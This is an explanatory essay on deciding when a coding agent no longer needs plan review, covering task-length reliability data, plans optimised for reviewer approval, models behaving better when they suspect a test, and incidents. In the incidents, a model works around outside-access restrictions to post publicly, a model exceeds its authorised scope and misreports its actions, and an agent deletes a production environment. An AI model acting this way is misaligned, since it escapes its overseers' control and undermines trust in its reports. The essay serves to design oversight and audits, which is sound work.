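Engineers who no longer read plans for form changes have time to spare, and they are likely to give bigger tasks to an agent that rarely fails on forms. This can extend the agent's autonomy without anyone deciding to do so. For example, an engineer might ask the agent to rebuild the whole settings section. That still counts as "changes to existing forms", so nobody reads the plan, even though the agent's record includes no work of that kind.

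METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how reliability falls as tasks get longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that METR predicts the agent will complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, at 16 hours or more, where 16 hours was the longest horizon its tasks could reliably measure. The commentator Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the model's horizon for 80% success was only about four hours.

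METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If such a curve passes through those two points, the odds of success are 16 divided by the task's length in hours.

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success | Expected failures in 60 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 97% | 2 |
| 2 hours | 89% | 7 |
| 4 hours | 80% | 12 |
| 8 hours | 67% | 20 |
| 16 hours | 50% | 30 |

These figures are rough, partly because 16 hours is a minimum. But they show how a team could promote an agent based on 60 half-hour tasks, start giving it a day's work at a time, and see ten times as many failures.

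Newer models can handle longer tasks. In November 2026 METR published the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. So by the time a team wants to assign longer tasks, a model may exist that can do them. But the record will be from a different model, so the team will have to give the old results less weight.

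A team also can't assume that each extension will go as smoothly as the last. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between task lengths of about 2 and 30 minutes, but it rose steadily with length beyond that. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

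Task length only partly explains whether an agent succeeds. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A team could build a perfect record from tasks in the first third alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

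The newest METR tests also include work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Planning a new feature probably takes more of this kind of judgement than adding a field to a form.

On real work, the reliable range may be much shorter than four hours. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raises OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He is arguing against forecasts of very fast progress, and AI research is harder than most form changes. But METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than most real jobs. The research group Epoch AI reached a similar verdict when it tried six models on its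 own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

A success rate becomes hard to interpret when the work changes. From March to October 2026, OpenAI's estimate of how often agents succeeded unaided rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours. The company warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, according to a Russian-language report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The figures understate the agents' improvement if staff gave them harder tasks, and overstate it if staff learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

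A team can deal with most of this by adding a time limit to the task class. An engineer estimates how long each task would take a person, and the promotion applies only to tasks up to the length covered by the record, say two hours. Longer tasks go back to plan review until they have their own record.

### What the reviewer was adding

In the form example, reviewers sent back two plans that would have caused serious faults as first written, and one approved plan did cause one. If the corrections worked, the team saw one failure in 60 with review and should expect about three in 60 without it. The promotion rule allowed for this by including the failures that plans would have caused if left uncorrected. A team that counted only failures in finished work would see its failure rate triple when review stopped and might think the agent had got worse.

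Counting first drafts captures the corrections but may miss other help. An engineer who expects to see a plan can write a vague request, because the plan will show how the agent understood it. After promotion, the agent goes straight from the same vague request to code. In the API-key task, nobody would have asked the product manager whose time zone to use, and the agent would have chosen one.

Reviewers' corrections also tend to end up in the agent's instruction files. Once the reviews stop, engineers have fewer occasions to update those files, while the codebase keeps changing. Engineers also learn about the codebase by reading plans, so someone who hasn't read one for six months may be slower to notice that a diff has left out the cache. These effects seem likely, but no one has published measurements of them for coding agents.

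Removing a reviewer can also help, since corrections sometimes damage sound plans, as they did in the experiment with everyday tasks. A team therefore has to measure the effect of its reviews. Testing for the vague requests takes fairly little effort. Before promotion, engineers write 20 requests as if nobody would see the plan, and the team then grades the first drafts.

### Plans that get better at winning approval

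An agent's plans can become easier to approve without leading to better code. Training is one possible cause. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. If the score depends on whether a person or another model likes a plan, training rewards plans that only look sound as well as plans that are sound.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues demonstrated the effect with short programs in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained a model with feedback based on human approval, then asked people to judge its programs in a limited time. After the training, the programs were no more likely to be correct, but people wrongly accepted faulty ones about 18 percentage points more often. The model was much weaker than today's, and the participants were judging code, so the size of the effect may be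 quite different for plans. The study does show that training can raise approval without raising quality, even when nobody intends it.

An agent can also adapt to a particular reviewer without any training. Suppose a reviewer sends back every plan that lacks a rollback step, and somebody adds a note about this to the instruction file. From then on, every plan has a rollback step and the approval rate goes up, but the agent may not carry out the step. For example, the final API-key plan included a rehearsal of the undo, which the agent skipped.

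Teams often want this kind of learning. If a reviewer keeps telling the agent to reuse an existing function, and the agent starts doing so, both the plans and the code improve. But a team can't tell from the approval rate whether this has happened or the plans have only gained the right headings. Counting escaped defects doesn't help either, because reviewers corrected the early plans before the agent built them, so few of the early faults could have reached customers.

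A better test is to have the same coding model build from uncorrected first drafts of plans, early and late in the record, on throwaway branches. If reviewers approved far more of the late plans but the code built from them has just as many faults, the agent has mostly learned what its reviewers like.

### Whether agents behave differently when observed

More worryingly, a model may behave well because it recognises that someone is checking. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information from a user, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%.

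However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use. Anthropic reported a related result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that autumn. When its researchers suppressed internal signals linked to recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some scenarios.

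Those models are now old, and later findings are mixed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its evaluations included a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Such tasks should be harder than invented scenarios for a model to tell apart from real work. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor, so it is harder to find out whether the model suspects it is being tested.

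The UK government's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people install. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that these attacks were simulated. Both results can be right, because a model may respect limits well in one kind of task and badly in another. This is a reason for a team to test its agent on the team's own work.

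No published evidence shows that agents write worse code on ordinary tasks because nobody will review their plans. The concern rests on tests that gave models an opportunity or a reason to misbehave, and such situations are probably rare in work like adding a field to a form. The rates of misbehavior in those tests are therefore not forecasts for ordinary work. A clean record under review is not evidence against the concern either, because the agent had reason to expect that somebody would check every task in it.

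Behaviour can also depend on review because the tool gives the agent different instructions in different modes, and this may matter more in practice. In plan mode, the tool tells the agent to wait for approval, and that text disappears when the team stops using plan mode. In the study of overeager agents, removing one sentence about consent made Claude Code start going beyond what it was asked to do. Such a change can matter even if the model doesn't reason about whether anyone is watching. A team can reduce the risk by keeping the instructions the same after promotion, except for the one to wait for approval.

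### Harm from actions that no plan mentioned

Some of the best-documented failures involve steps the agent took while trying to finish its task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The evaluation used a public benchmark whose instructions are to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then opened a pull request on the public repository.

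OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen the model's method for training a small language model faster, and several later records cite it. The technical work was good, and a plan for it would probably have been good too. The plan would have included reporting to Slack, and a careful reviewer might have noticed that the benchmark required something else. But OpenAI could not have learned from any series of approved plans that the model would keep looking for a way around a restriction. Earlier models had given up at that point, so their record would have been falsely reassuring.

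A log of what the agent does after the tool refuses an action would have been more useful. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each action can look acceptable by itself. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor.

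With GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, OpenAI found the problem before release. On September 28, 2026, the company said it had shelved the model's planned October launch. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back and did not always report its actions accurately. Mint also reports that it sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had also become more persistent, which OpenAI had to weigh against the unauthorised behaviour.

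A plan record could have given some warning here, but only if engineers had compared each approved plan with the diff and the command log and so seen that the extra actions departed from the plan. A record of only approvals, or of the agent's own summaries, could have looked excellent. Greater persistence might even have looked like progress, since the agent would have finished more tasks. The press reports give no failure rates, so it is unclear how soon a team doing ordinary coding would have noticed the problem.

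A team can't count on each version to be at least as restrained as the one before. OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as better at staying within scope than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short on the same point. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

The cause of the third incident is disputed. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, stopped working in one region for about 13 hours. The *Financial Times* reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it decided to "delete and re-create the environment", as quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, one of whom said the engineers had let the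 agent work without intervening, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

Amazon blames the outage on user error, saying that somebody had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions under which a person or program acts, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It says the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. By default, Kiro requests authorisation before taking any action, according to Amazon's statement in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

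Amazon has an interest in defending its product, and the newspaper's sources are anonymous, but the two accounts are compatible. The agent may have chosen to delete the environment, and its role may have wrongly allowed it to. If the agent wrote a plan that included the deletion, a reviewer could have stopped it. A record of earlier good plans would not have helped, because plans don't usually list everything the agent's account has permission to do, so someone would have had to check the role itself. Amazon responded by adding supervision, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

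### Testing whether the record carries over

Before giving an agent more autonomy, a team can compare its work on similar tasks with and without review. The team should assign the tasks at random, because engineers would otherwise keep the difficult ones for review and make unreviewed work look better than it is. With three groups, the team can also separate the effect of the reviewer's corrections from any change in the agent's behaviour. The figures below are invented and assume 100 tasks in each group.

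| How the agent works | Tasks with a serious fault |
| --- | --- |
| It waits for approval, and an engineer reviews and corrects the plan | 4 |
| It waits for approval, and an engineer approves the first draft without changes | 9 |
| It builds its first draft without waiting | 15 |

The corrections account for the five-fault difference between the first two groups. The six-fault difference between the last two comes from the agent working differently when it doesn't have to wait. All the code goes through the same tests and code review before anyone merges it, and the code reviewers don't know which group a task belongs to. If engineers write their requests before the draw, the comparison leaves out the effect of vague requests, so some engineers should know the group before they write.

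In this example, a hundred tasks per group would be enough to show that removing review makes a difference, but not to show why. The true gap between the last two groups could plausibly be anywhere from 3 fewer faults to 15 more. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between fault rates of 9% and 15%, the team would need about 460 tasks per group, which few teams could manage within one task class. Repeating old tasks on throwaway branches is quicker, but one attempt at each isn't enough. OpenAI warns that its replays did not always produce the same unwanted action, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. METR runs each of its tasks six times.

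Staged release limits the damage if the comparison was wrong. The team gives unreviewed changes to 1% of customers, waits, and then extends them to more. In the API-key example, the first version of the plan would have locked out 1% of existing customers instead of all of them, and the team would have stopped the release when those customers complained. Staged release works best for faults that people notice quickly. It would not reveal that keys expire at the wrong hour until some had expired. It also can't limit the damage from a migration that changes a shared database, because that affects everyone at once.

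After promotion, the team needs audits that neither the agent nor the engineer who wrote the request can anticipate. Engineers should know that audits take place, but the team should pick tasks at random only after the agent has finished them, so that the request and the agent's instructions can't be different for audited tasks. The auditor reads the code and the full command log, including anything the tool refused and what the agent tried next. A small number of audits can easily miss serious problems. If 5% of the agent's unreviewed tasks have one and the auditor recognises every case, there is a 36% chance that 20 audits will find nothing, and a 10% chance that 45 will.
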